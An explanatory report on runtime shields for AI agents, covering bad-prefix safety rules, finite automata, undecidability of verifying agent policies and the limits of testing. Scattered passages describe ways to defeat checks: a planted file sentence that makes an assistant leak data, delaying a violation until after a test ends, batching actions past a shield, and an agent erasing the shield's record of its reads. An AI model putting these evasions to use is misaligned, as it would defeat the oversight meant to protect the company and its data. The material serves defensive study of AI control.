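# Runtime shields built from bad-prefix safety rules, as an answer to undecidable verification

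## Agents, policies, traces and automata

A runtime shield is software that sits between an automated agent and the tools the agent acts through. It tracks what the agent has done, checks each action the agent proposes, and blocks any action that would break a stated safety rule. Security researchers developed much of the theory around 2000 for untrusted programs. In the 2010s, other researchers adapted it to reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial, error and reward, and shields are now also used with agents built on language models. Shields are appealing largely because they work without predicting whether an agent will follow a rule. For some broad kinds of agent, no algorithm can make that prediction correctly in every case.

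*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a language-model agent as a system in which the model selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robot movements. Some of those steps are irreversible, and the survey's examples include an unauthorised payment.

For example, an office assistant of this kind can read files, send messages to people outside the company, and have content cleared for release by a human reviewer, who checks and approves what it has read. The company's one rule is that after reading a file, the assistant may not send a message until it gets clearance. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) applies a closely related rule to downloaded programs, except that its ban on messages after a file read is permanent.

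### Actions, traces and policies

An action is a single step with an effect outside the agent. The assistant needs only three symbols, `read`, `send` and `clear`. The finite set of these symbols is the alphabet, usually written Σ. `clear` is really an event, because the reviewer decides when it happens, and its symbol has to come from the review system. Ferrando (2026) writes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that an action is approved "is not approval evidence".

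A trace is the sequence of actions and events in one run, in order. It may be finite, or infinite for a service that never shuts down; `Σ*` stands for the set of all finite traces and `Σ^ω` for the set of all infinite ones. Some short traces show how the company's rule works:

- `read clear send` is fine, and so is `send read`, because the message left before the assistant had read anything.
- `read send` breaks the rule.
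- `clear read send` breaks it too, since the reviewer approved nothing that came later.
- `read clear read send` breaks it at the last step, because the second read brings the ban back.

Real tool calls also carry data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an email-and-payments assistant with actions like `transfer(to, amount)`. Because the possible recipients and amounts are unlimited, the alphabet becomes infinite. The three-symbol alphabet omits this data, so the rule cannot treat a message to the company's lawyer differently from a message to a stranger.

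A policy is a function that maps the agent's history, including whatever it has seen in files and requests, to a next action or to probabilities over next actions. For a language-model assistant, the policy is the combination of trained weights, prompt and surrounding code. One policy can produce many traces, because users ask for different things, files contain different text, and the model usually samples its words at random.

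A policy class is a set of policies of one kind, such as all finite-state controllers (agents with a fixed, finite memory) or all programs in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation). The class matters because a general method must give the right answer for every policy in it, including those an adversary wrote. This is harder than proving one particular program safe, which people can often do by hand.

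A specification states which behaviours are acceptable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it as a set of allowed traces. A policy meets the specification if every trace it can produce is in the set. The policy doesn't have to be useful, so an assistant that never does anything meets the company's rule.

The word "policy" has more than one meaning in the literature. Schneider's "security policy" is the rule that marks some executions as unacceptable. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a "trace policy" as a set of forbidden finite histories, and Ray defines a policy as a set of infinite traces. These are all specifications in the sense above. Alshiekh and colleagues, like most people in reinforcement learning, use "policy" for what the agent follows.

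The ambiguity of "policy" can badly mislead readers. *Tether* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring agents, gives machine-checked proofs about a user's "policy" that cover traces of any length. These proofs establish that a bad state cannot arise while the system applies the user's written rule. They do not establish how the agent would behave on its own, though a reader could take them to mean that the agent has been verified. In this report, "policy" always means what the agent follows, and "specification" means what somebody else demands of it.

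### Finite automata and regular languages

A shield has to remember enough of the past to judge the next action. The simplest useful form of memory is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It consists of a finite set of states, an input alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. The automaton reads a word one symbol at a time, moving as δ dictates, and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. ("Word" is the automata theorist's term for any sequence of symbols, so a trace is a word.)

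A light switch is an example of a two-state automaton. Its symbols are `press` and `wait`, its start state is Off, and its only accepting state is On.

| Current state | after `press` | after `wait` |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Off |
| On | Off | On |

Suppose the automaton reads the word `press wait press press`. The first `press` takes it from Off to On, `wait` leaves it at On, the second `press` takes it back to Off, and the third takes it to On. On is an accepting state, so the automaton accepts the word. Without the last symbol, the run would end at Off and the automaton would reject. The automaton accepts exactly the words with an odd number of presses, but however long the word is, it stores only one bit and not the number of presses.

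A language is a set of words, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly those words. The set of words with an odd number of presses is regular. Every finite set of words is also regular, since an automaton can have a separate branch for each word. A language is not regular if recognizing it requires counting without bound.

If the company changed its rule so that each clearance allowed only one message, an acceptable trace would need at least as many clearances as messages at every point. No DFA can recognise exactly these traces. A DFA with k states must reach the same state after two different numbers of opening clearances, i and j with i < j, because there are k + 1 possible numbers from 0 to k. If j messages then follow in each case, the DFA must accept both traces or reject both. But j clearances are enough for j messages and i clearances are not, so the DFA is wrong about one of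 the traces.

Capping the number of unused clearances makes the rule regular again. If the cap is ten, a finite automaton can check the rule with eleven states for the running balance and one for "rule broken". Even without a cap, an ordinary program with a counter can easily check the rule, which shows that a rule can be decidable without being regular. Amer and colleagues make the same point with correctly nested brackets, which a program can easily check although no finite automaton can.

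Regular rules suit a shield because each check is one table lookup and the memory never grows. Schneider did not restrict his automata to finitely many states, but he thought finite storage would lose little in practice, because the rules that real systems enforced needed only a modest amount.

### Testing, verifying and enforcing

The company could gain some assurance about its assistant by running it a few thousand times and looking through the traces. This gives a failure rate under the test conditions. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) repeat an old warning that testing can often reveal the presence of failures but not their absence. Three symbols make 59,049 different traces of length ten and about 3.5 billion of length twenty, not counting the different file contents that might lead to them. An assistant that breaks the rule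 only after reading a file with one particular sentence in it will pass every test whose files lack that sentence. Because untrusted content can steer what an agent proposes, outsiders who want a leak have good reason to write that sentence.

Static verification tries to prove, before a program first runs, that all its possible traces comply with the policy. Schneider says that a program proved compliant needs no runtime check, so a shield would be redundant. In proof-carrying code, one of his examples, the program comes with a proof that the receiving machine can check before running it.

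Checking before execution differs for two kinds of agent. Some agents write a complete plan first. The plan is a finite list of actions, so it can be checked against a regular specification by running the DFA on the list. Other agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no list to check, only a policy. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, 15 check before execution, and most of those require a finite workflow laid out in advance.

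Könighofer and colleagues regard verifying a learning agent in advance as hopeless, even when the agent is in fact safe, because nobody knows how it will behave and its behaviour is often random. That reason seems weaker for a model whose weights no longer change, since its policy is fixed and written down, though enormous. The undecidability theorems present a separate obstacle for policy classes that contain all programs, and more computing power does not remove it.

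Enforcement replaces the question "what might this policy ever do?" with "may this action follow this history?". Amer and colleagues write the check as a computable function that takes the trace so far, followed by the proposed action, and returns stop or go. They call this component a monitor, but this report calls it a shield because it can intervene, whereas a monitor need only observe and report. The second question is often easy to answer, but the answer covers less. Dantas and colleagues point out that a runtime check cannot verify actions the agent has not generated yet. A clean record under a shield also does not show whether the assistant would have leaked a file without one. Reading the logs afterwards is useful for audits but comes too late to prevent anything.

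### Where the shield sits

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield, usually called pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions; after an uncleared read, the assistant's list would omit `send`. A post-shield acts after the agent chooses, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones. The researchers' algorithms make fairly mild assumptions about the learner's inputs and outputs and almost none about its inner workings, which is why shields look promising for agents that nobody can analyse.

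Designs also differ in what happens after a refusal. Schneider's basic mechanism terminates the program, while Ray's gate can block the action or replace it with another. For the office assistant, blocking just the message seems the sensible choice, since the assistant can then ask for clearance and try again.

A blocked `send` is an attempt without an effect. If the shield's memory counted attempts as effects, a single refused message would put the run in permanent violation, and a strict shield would then refuse everything that followed. Ferrando therefore records attempts in an audit log, separate from the sequence of completed effects to which the specification applies.

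Ferrando also sets out conditions under which blocking prevents every unsafe effect. Applied to the assistant, they come to this:

- Every effect passes through the shield. If the assistant can also run a script that uploads files, the upload has to count as `send`. Schneider warned that some ways of sending messages may lie deep inside a system, and that the rule's author must find them all.
- The shield deals with one action at a time. Suppose the assistant requests a `read` and a `send` together. The shield checks the `send` against a history with no read in it and lets it go, the `read` finishes first, and the executed trace is `read send`.
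- The shield rejects every action that would break the specification, and does so before the action's release. A warning that arrives after dispatch may help with the clean-up, but the message has gone.
- A rejection really holds the action back, and so does a crash or a timeout in the shield.

A shield may be able to see an action without being able to stop it. In Ferrando's software, a request sent over the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools, may be either blockable or merely visible, depending on how the connection is configured. Schneider points out that no mechanism can, even in principle, enforce a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing. The rule becomes enforceable if it counts execution steps instead of seconds. Schneider also requires the shield to be isolated from the assistant, because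 an assistant that can edit the shield's memory can erase the record of its own reads.

Even if the company gets all of this right, it still has no proof that the assistant's policy is safe. Someone may yet find a proof for this particular policy, but no general method covers the class it belongs to, so the company cannot count on getting one. Ray's definitions suggest two guarantees to ask of runtime checking instead. Soundness means that the executed trace never breaks the specification, whatever the agent proposes. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a shield that blocks everything is sound. Transparency means that the shield leaves a run unchanged if it would have complied anyway. The remaining questions are which specifications allow both, and how much the two guarantees help someone who wanted to know whether the assistant itself was safe.

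## Why no algorithm can check every policy in advance

Before its assistant runs, a company may want a safety checker, a program that takes any assistant's code and determines, correctly and in finite time, whether that assistant could ever send a message after an uncleared read. If assistants can be arbitrary programs, nobody can write such a checker. The proof is short, and its assumptions show which kinds of assistant it does not cover.

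### From halting to safety

In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract computer, the Turing machine, which follows a finite list of instructions and reads and writes on an unlimited tape. He proved that some yes-or-no questions about these machines are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly, in finite time, for every machine. One such question is whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. This is a safety question. If the symbol is `send`, for example, it becomes the question of whether an assistant will ever send a message. Textbooks usually credit Turing with the halting problem, which is whether a given program ever stops on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that the word "halt" is absent from his paper and that his machines are meant to run forever. Stephen Kleene published a proof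 about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

The halting and printing problems translate easily into each other, and most later work starts from halting. In the usual proof, we assume that some program D decides halting. A programmer could then write a program q that takes the code of a program p and uses D to find out whether p halts when given its own code. If D answers that p halts, q loops forever; otherwise, q halts. When q is given its own code, it therefore loops if D answers that q halts, and halts if D answers that q loops. D is wrong in both cases, so no such D exists.

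Anyone with a working safety checker could build D out of it:

1. Take any machine M and any input w.
2. Write a policy that simulates M on w in private memory, without reading a file, sending a message or doing anything else visible. If the simulated machine halts, the policy does `read` and then `send`.
3. If M halts on w, the policy's trace is `read send`, which breaks the company's rule. If M runs forever, the policy never acts at all, and the empty trace complies.
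4. Run the safety checker on the policy's code. "Unsafe" means that M halts on w, and "safe" means that it does not.

A program can carry out step 2 for every M and w, so a checker that was right about every policy would decide halting, which is impossible. The company's rule is already very simple, and simplifying it further would not help, because the difficulty comes from the policy. The same steps work for any specification that lets an agent do nothing and forbids some finite trace the agent can produce, with that trace in place of `read send`.

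Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this construction to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). Their program runs an arbitrary machine and, if that machine halts, runs a routine that harms people. Predicting whether the program will cause harm would therefore require deciding whether the machine halts. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the brightest people.

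The theorem is right, but it does not support a conclusion that strong. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as requiring a control strategy that predicts whether a whole run will do harm, then permits or disables the run accordingly. A device that stops one harmful action midway through a run does not need that prediction. They also consider restricting the class of programs, but reject the idea because they expect a superintelligence to run on a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. However, many programs in Turing-complete languages are easy to verify.

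In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if two programs that behave alike either both have it or both lack it, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of a machine whose description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Similarly, a checker can determine whether an assistant's code contains a `send` instruction, but it cannot determine, for every assistant, whether that instruction will ever run.

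The halting problem is undecidable even for programs that only search through numbers, as well as for contrived programs that run on their own code, like the one in the halting proof. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that uses these search programs. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that this is undecidable.

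For any equation, we can write a program A that searches for a solution and, if it finds one, behaves from then on like a program that has the property in question. Program B makes the same search but then behaves like a program that lacks the property. If the equation has a solution, an algorithm that decides the property must answer yes for A and no for B. If it has none, A and B both search forever and behave identically, so the algorithm must give the same answer for both. Comparing the two answers would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can do.

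### What the agent can remember

The halting argument works only if the policy can simulate any machine, which takes unlimited memory. With less memory, an algorithm can often answer the company's question. In *Are Agents Just Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) propose sorting agents by what they can remember from one step to the next. The table applies their idea to a rule in the form of a DFA, and adds neural networks that make a single pass over a bounded input.

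| Policy class | Memory | Can an algorithm decide safety? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, one pass | None between inputs | Yes, by trying every input | Image classifier |
| Finite-state controller | A fixed number of states | Yes, by searching pairs of states | Rule-based chatbot |
| Pushdown controller | A stack of unfinished tasks | Yes, by tabulating what each sub-task can do | Manager agent that delegates nested tasks |
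| Program with unlimited memory | Files it can rewrite and reread | No | Open-ended research agent |

Suppose the office assistant follows a fixed chart with three states. In Idle it may send a message, or read a file and move to Waiting. In Waiting it may read more files, and it moves to Ready when clearance arrives. In Ready it may send, which takes it back to Idle, or read another file and stay in Ready. The company's rule also needs three states: Clean, Uncleared (after a read with no later clearance) and Broken. The check runs the chart and the rule side by side and records every pair of states that some sequence of actions can reach. One path through the pairs goes wrong:

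- `read` leads from (Idle, Clean) to (Waiting, Uncleared);
- `clear` leads on to (Ready, Clean);
- `read` leads on to (Ready, Uncleared);
- `send` leads on to (Idle, Broken).

The path is also the counterexample, `read clear read send`. The designer mistakenly let the assistant stay in Ready after reading a new file, when it should return to Waiting. After that repair, the search finds only (Idle, Clean), (Waiting, Uncleared) and (Ready, Clean). None of these pairs contains Broken, so the assistant complies on traces of every length. The search must end because k controller states and m rule states form at most k × m pairs, which is nine here.

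A language model can still make the choices in such a design. Koohestani and colleagues describe a controller in which the model picks among the arrows of a fixed chart but cannot add new ones. The search covers every choice the model might make, so nobody has to analyse the model's weights. This can cause false alarms, because the search may find a violation along an arrow that the model would never take. If the designer can put probabilities on the choices, an algorithm can also compute the chance of a violation, such as a travel agent booking a flight without the user's confirmation, though the result is only as accurate as those probabilities.

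An agent that splits its work into sub-tasks, and those into further sub-tasks, has to remember each unfinished task while it works on the one inside it. To do this, it needs a stack as well as a fixed chart. The agent puts the current task on top of the stack, works on the sub-task, and then takes the old task off again. Since the nesting can go to any depth, the agent has infinitely many possible situations, and a plain search through them may never end.

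An algorithm can get round this because the agent can only look at the top of the stack. For each sub-task and each pair of controller and rule states in which it can begin, the algorithm works out the pairs in which it can finish. It records these in a finite table, which it fills in repeated passes, using the entries for inner tasks to work out the outer ones, until a pass adds nothing new. The completed table shows whether Broken is reachable. Some other questions about pushdown automata remain undecidable, including whether two of them accept the same language, as Koohestani and colleagues note.

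An agent that can write unlimited notes and reread any of them can simulate a Turing machine, so the halting argument applies to it. Even finite-state agents can simulate one together if they share an unlimited store, which serves as the tape.

Language-model agents don't all fall into the same computational class. In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) proves that a model with a finite context window (the stretch of text it can take into account) and no other memory is equivalent to a finite-state machine. The company's question is therefore decidable for such a model. The proof assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token, but random choice would only add branches to a search. Searching all the states is impossible in practice, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, the number of possible windows has about 470,000 digits.

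Viriyasuthee places agents that break tasks into nested sub-tasks in the pushdown class, including those that use ReAct, a common loop of alternating reasoning and tool use. Such an agent gains full Turing-machine power if it can rewrite an external memory, or if it can look up its own past steps using an unlimited supply of labels. Koohestani and colleagues originally put ReAct in the Turing-complete class, but their January 2026 revision makes its class depend on whether the surrounding software limits the agent's notes. The revised view seems right, since the same loop can run with or without a storage quota. An office assistant with a notes folder of unlimited size belongs to the undecidable class.

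Many jobs don't require unlimited memory. An agent booking a flight to London for under $500 has to track a destination, a date, a budget and a confirmation, and a designer can give each of these a finite list of values. Open-ended research is harder to represent with a fixed set of states. Alfonseca and colleagues were thinking of problems like epidemics and climate change when they dismissed restricted programs, and their pessimism is more plausible for those problems.

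### Evidence of violation and evidence of safety

Undecidability affects safe and unsafe programs differently. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and must decide whether each may run. Each program is a policy, and the simplest rule he considers is that it must never perform one forbidden operation. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For an unsafe program, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes to break the rule, since anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the violation. Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds a certificate for any unsafe program.

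Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 rules out any scheme of certificates that covers every safe program and no unsafe one. With such a scheme, a checker could search for a certificate of safety and a certificate of violation at the same time. One search would have to succeed, and the checker would then have decided whether the program is safe.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and readable, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, although people have checked it up to 4 × 10^18. When he ran the program for a million steps, it never performed the forbidden operation. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, performed it at step 1,001.

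Some other rules are even harder to check because neither compliance nor violation always has a certificate. Examples are the rules that published output must not depend on a secret and that every request must eventually get an answer. A request that has waited a year may still get its answer tomorrow, so the wait doesn't prove a violation.

Letting the checker flip coins does not help. Suppose a randomised checker gave the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every program. A deterministic checker could then simulate it on longer and longer sequences of coin flips, adding up the probability of each answer until one passed 1/2. That answer would be correct, so the deterministic checker would decide the question, which is impossible.

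A rulebook is sound if it never clears an unsafe program. Every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs, because if it omitted only finitely many, adding them would produce a complete sound rulebook, which cannot exist. Pérez-Acle shows how to write one of the missing programs. It contains the rulebook's own verifier and searches for a certificate that would clear the program itself. If it finds one, it performs the forbidden operation. A sound rulebook therefore cannot have such a certificate, so the program searches forever, does no harm, and is never cleared. Adding it to the rulebook creates a new rulebook, which omits another safe program built the same way. The program consists of the verifier plus a fixed wrapper, so a rulebook of n bits omits a safe program of about n bits. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, with a wrapper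 of about 940 characters, and none performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

Engineers already use incomplete checks. The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Cautious checks vary widely in how many safe programs or models they reject. Pérez-Acle checked every finite-state model with three states and passed only those with no forbidden operation. This passed 71.9% of the safe models, but only 47.3% at five states. On the 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in his test language, more careful methods certified 98.2% as safe or unsafe, with no mistakes.

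### Time limits, and how often short tests fail

Real systems usually cut a program off after some time. If the rule only concerns the first T steps, the question is decidable, because the checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it breaks the rule. By Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3, no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, even if it reads the code.

The proof again turns a checker against itself. For any checker, there is a program d_T that runs the checker on d_T's own code with time limit T. If the verdict is "safe", d_T performs the forbidden operation, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing. A verdict that arrives with time to spare is wrong either way. Write t for the checker's running time on d_T, ℓ for the length of the checker's input, and g for the slowdown when one program runs another. The bound is then

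C · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c,

where C and c do not depend on T, and ℓ grows only like the logarithm of T. On an ordinary random-access computer g is linear, so for large T the checker needs at least a fixed fraction of T steps. Pérez-Acle tried this with eight checkers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was right every time. The other seven were wrong on their own adversary at every limit. They included one that ran the program for half the time, one that looked for the forbidden operation in the code, and one that flipped a coin.

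These programs are built to defeat the checker, and ordinary ones may be much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of length 24, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2%, or roughly one in 200 of all programs of that length. A 16-step test wrongly passed 2.9% of them, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

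A short test is quite good at catching programs that are unsafe by accident, at least in this population of random instruction strings. Such strings seldom contain a working delay, and most of the unsafe ones misbehaved within about six steps. Programs that people or language models write contain many deliberate loops and waits, and Pérez-Acle expects other populations to have different rates. His error counts also leave out programs whose safety he could not determine, and a very late violation is most likely to be among those.

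The figures give no assurance against someone who knows the test. A program that counts down from 63 before it misbehaves does so at step 129, one step after a 128-step test has ended. A larger starting number would get it past a longer test. Similarly, the outsider from the earlier example, who plants a sentence in a file to make the assistant leak it, can add "next week" to the sentence to delay the leak until after the test.

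### Real machines are finite

The undecidability theorems do not strictly apply to real agents, because every real computer has limited memory and is therefore a finite-state machine. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations. If it has not broken the rule after 2^m steps, it must have repeated a configuration, and from then on it repeats the same cycle.

Pérez-Acle replies in his Corollary 4.1 that checking can be infeasible. Replacing the time limit T with 2^m in his earlier argument gives a program of about m bits on which an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps. For 64 bits (eight bytes) of memory, 2^64 steps would take nearly 600 years at a billion steps a second. The checker also needs at least about as much memory as the programs it judges, because otherwise a program of the permitted size could contain the checker and do the opposite of its verdict.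 Both bounds concern the worst case. Checking the office assistant's three-state chart takes only a handful of steps, even if it runs on a computer with gigabytes of memory, because its designer kept the number of relevant states small.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, and propose building only systems that are certain to halt. A neural network that makes one pass over an input of L bits always finishes, so an algorithm can try all 2^L inputs and judge each output. For 100 bits that is about 10^30 runs, though they mention methods that need less computation because they use the network's structure. An agent loses the guarantee of halting when its software keeps calling the model until the model's output ends the loop. Melo and colleagues would restore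 it with a global step counter, or with a built-in parameter that eventually forces the model into a final state. They also suggest a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward. This seems weaker than a counter, since it encourages the system to stop but doesn't force it to.

However, guaranteed halting is not enough to make safety checkable. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample that adapts easily to the office assistant. Suppose that on a request of n characters, the assistant simulates a machine M for n steps, does `read send` if M has halted by then, and otherwise stops. This assistant halts on every request, but it is safe on all requests if and only if M never halts, so no algorithm can check all assistants of this kind. The designer must also limit the length of the inputs, including files and tool results. The networks that Melo and colleagues discuss have fixed-length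 inputs, so the argument holds for them.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite configuration gives no information about the next. This hardly matters for a company with a single fixed installation, but it does if the assistant may later move to a larger machine. Any violation happens after finitely many steps and uses a finite amount of memory. A program is therefore safe at every memory size exactly when it is safe with unlimited memory, which is again undecidable.

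Melo and colleagues state that a system that always halts need not be safe. An assistant could leak a file on its second step and then halt. Halting and bounded inputs only make it possible, in principle, to check whether a system is safe. For practical use, they suggest skipping verification and having a judge function check each output while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the software substitutes one that the judge accepts. This works for any model that halts, but the judge has to run every time and the answer is sometimes less useful. They write that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

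## Safety rules written as sets of bad prefixes

A shield has only the finite history so far, so it can use a rule if every violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. The company's rule qualifies because once a trace contains `read send`, nothing the assistant does later can unsend the message. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, and the idea is older than shields.

### Safety and liveness

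*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the requirements on programs with several processes into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen, such as the program terminating. The first safety property Lamport proves is that, when two processes share a buffer, the producer never adds a message when the buffer is full and the consumer never takes one when it is empty. Robert Floyd had already shown how to prove facts about single programs that run and then stop. Lamport recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that he had to generalise Floyd's two categories because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop.

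The 1977 definitions were informal. Lamport made safety precise in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985), which also restated safety in the form that Kupferman and Vardi later used. Alpern and Schneider reason that if a run violates a safety property, some "bad thing" must have happened at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run could remedy it, since otherwise the run might still comply.

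In symbols, let P be the specification, given as a set of allowed infinite traces. A finite trace u is a bad prefix for P if

u · y ∉ P for every infinite trace y,

where u · y means u followed by y. P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P begins with a bad prefix. To cover runs that end, Alpern and Schneider repeat the final state forever. For the assistant, we can add a fourth symbol, `other`, for any step the rule does not mention, such as opening a calendar. A finished run then counts as one that continues with `other` forever.

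Any extension of a bad prefix is also bad, because every continuation of the longer trace is a continuation of the shorter one. A violation is therefore permanent. A bad prefix is minimal if no shorter prefix of it is bad. For example, `read send clear` is bad but not minimal, because `read send` is already bad. Each bad prefix begins with exactly one minimal bad prefix, and the last action of that minimal prefix is the latest one a shield can stop to prevent the violation.

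The rule "every request is eventually answered" has no bad prefixes, since a late answer may still come. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one where every finite trace has some continuation that complies, so no finite trace is enough to establish a violation. Adding a deadline, as in "every request is answered within ten steps", makes the rule a safety property, and a request followed by ten steps without an answer is a bad prefix. A shield can recognise that violation, but blocking actions will not produce an answer.

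Alpern and Schneider also describe the two kinds of property in terms of topology, following a suggestion by Gordon Plotkin. Two infinite traces are close if they agree for a long time before they differ. Safety properties are then exactly the closed sets, which contain every trace that their members come arbitrarily close to. This means that a safety property allows an infinite trace if every finite prefix of it can be extended to an allowed trace. The rule about requests is not a safety property, because a trace where a request waits forever breaks the rule even though every finite prefix could still be followed by an answer. Liveness properties are the dense sets, which have a member arbitrarily close to any trace. The only property that is both safety and liveness is the one that allows every trace.

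Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose the company also requires that every read eventually gets clearance. The stricter rule is not a safety property, because `read other other other …` breaks it without containing a bad prefix. It is not a liveness property either, because `read send` is a bad prefix for it.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the set of all traces whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P. The liveness part consists of P together with all traces outside the safety part, so the two parts overlap in exactly P. The second set is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in it: if the trace can continue into P, that continuation is in the set, and if it cannot, all its continuations are outside the safety part and so in the set.

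The safety part of the stricter rule is the company's original rule. The two rules have the same bad prefixes, so a shield built from the stricter rule's bad prefixes would let an assistant wait for clearance forever.

### The assistant's rule as an automaton

*Verifying Regular Properties* (Katoen, 2019) defines a regular safety property as one whose bad prefixes form a regular language. Requiring only the minimal bad prefixes to form a regular language gives an equivalent definition, as Kfoury (2018) notes in *Regular Safety Properties*. To turn a DFA for the minimal bad prefixes into one for all bad prefixes, we make every transition out of an accepting state loop back to that state. To go the other way, we redirect those transitions to a non-accepting sink state.

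The company's rule is regular, because this expression describes its bad prefixes:

Σ* · `read` · (Σ ∖ {`clear`})* · `send` · Σ*

The star means "any number of these, including none". A bad prefix consists of any steps, then a read, then any steps except a clearance, then a message, then any steps. The expression matches exactly the bad prefixes, because a trace that does not match it can still comply by continuing with `other` forever.

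The DFA has three states. It starts in Clean, where no read is waiting for clearance. In Tainted, at least one read is waiting. Bad is the only accepting state, which means that the automaton "accepts" exactly the traces that break the rule. (Tainted and Bad are the states called Uncleared and Broken in the earlier check of the three-state chart.)

| Current state | after `read` | after `send` | after `clear` | after `other` |
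|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Tainted | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Tainted | Tainted | Bad | Clean | Tainted |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |

On the trace `clear read other send clear`, the automaton stays in Clean, moves to Tainted, stays there, moves to Bad and remains in Bad. The first four symbols are the minimal bad prefix. Neither `clear` prevents the violation, because the first comes before the read and the second comes after the send.

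Two states would not be enough, because the empty trace, `read` and `read send` must all lead to different states. Of the three, only `read send` is already bad. The other two differ because a `send` would be fine after the empty trace but bad after `read`.

In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) instead leave out both the Bad state and the `send` transition out of Tainted. Their machines are Büchi automata, which read infinite traces and accept a trace if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often. They prove that, for deterministic Büchi automata, the safety properties are the ones for which a missing transition can be the only cause of rejection.

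They also show how to extract the safety part of any rule written as such an automaton, by deleting the states from which no accepting state is reachable and making all the others accepting. In the automaton for the stricter rule, only Clean is accepting, so a run that stays in Tainted forever fails. The method makes Tainted accepting too, which gives the original rule.

### From temporal logic to automata

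Drawing automata by hand becomes tedious as rules get longer. Engineers often write rules in linear temporal logic (LTL) instead, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and X φ means that it holds at the next step. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step before that. φ W ψ ("weak until") is the same except that ψ may never come, in which case φ has to hold forever. The company's rule is

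G (`read` → (¬`send` W `clear`)).

With U in place of W, the formula expresses the stricter rule, which is not a safety property. This mistake is easy to make, but an algorithm can catch it by deciding whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property. The algorithm uses memory polynomial in the formula's length, though it may take exponential time.

Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, show how to get from a safety formula to a DFA for its bad prefixes. The construction goes roughly like this:

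1. Translate the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. Such an automaton may have several transitions for the same state and symbol, and it accepts a trace if at least one of its possible runs succeeds.
2. Delete every state from which the automaton cannot accept any infinite trace.
3. Build a DFA whose states are sets of the remaining states. After each symbol, the current set contains every state the Büchi automaton could be in.
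4. Make the empty set the accepting state. If the set is empty, no continuation can comply, so the prefix is bad.

The first step can produce a number of states exponential in n, the length of the formula. The third step can cause another exponential increase, because m states have 2^m subsets. The total number of states is at most 2^(2^O(n)), where O(n) means at most proportional to n.

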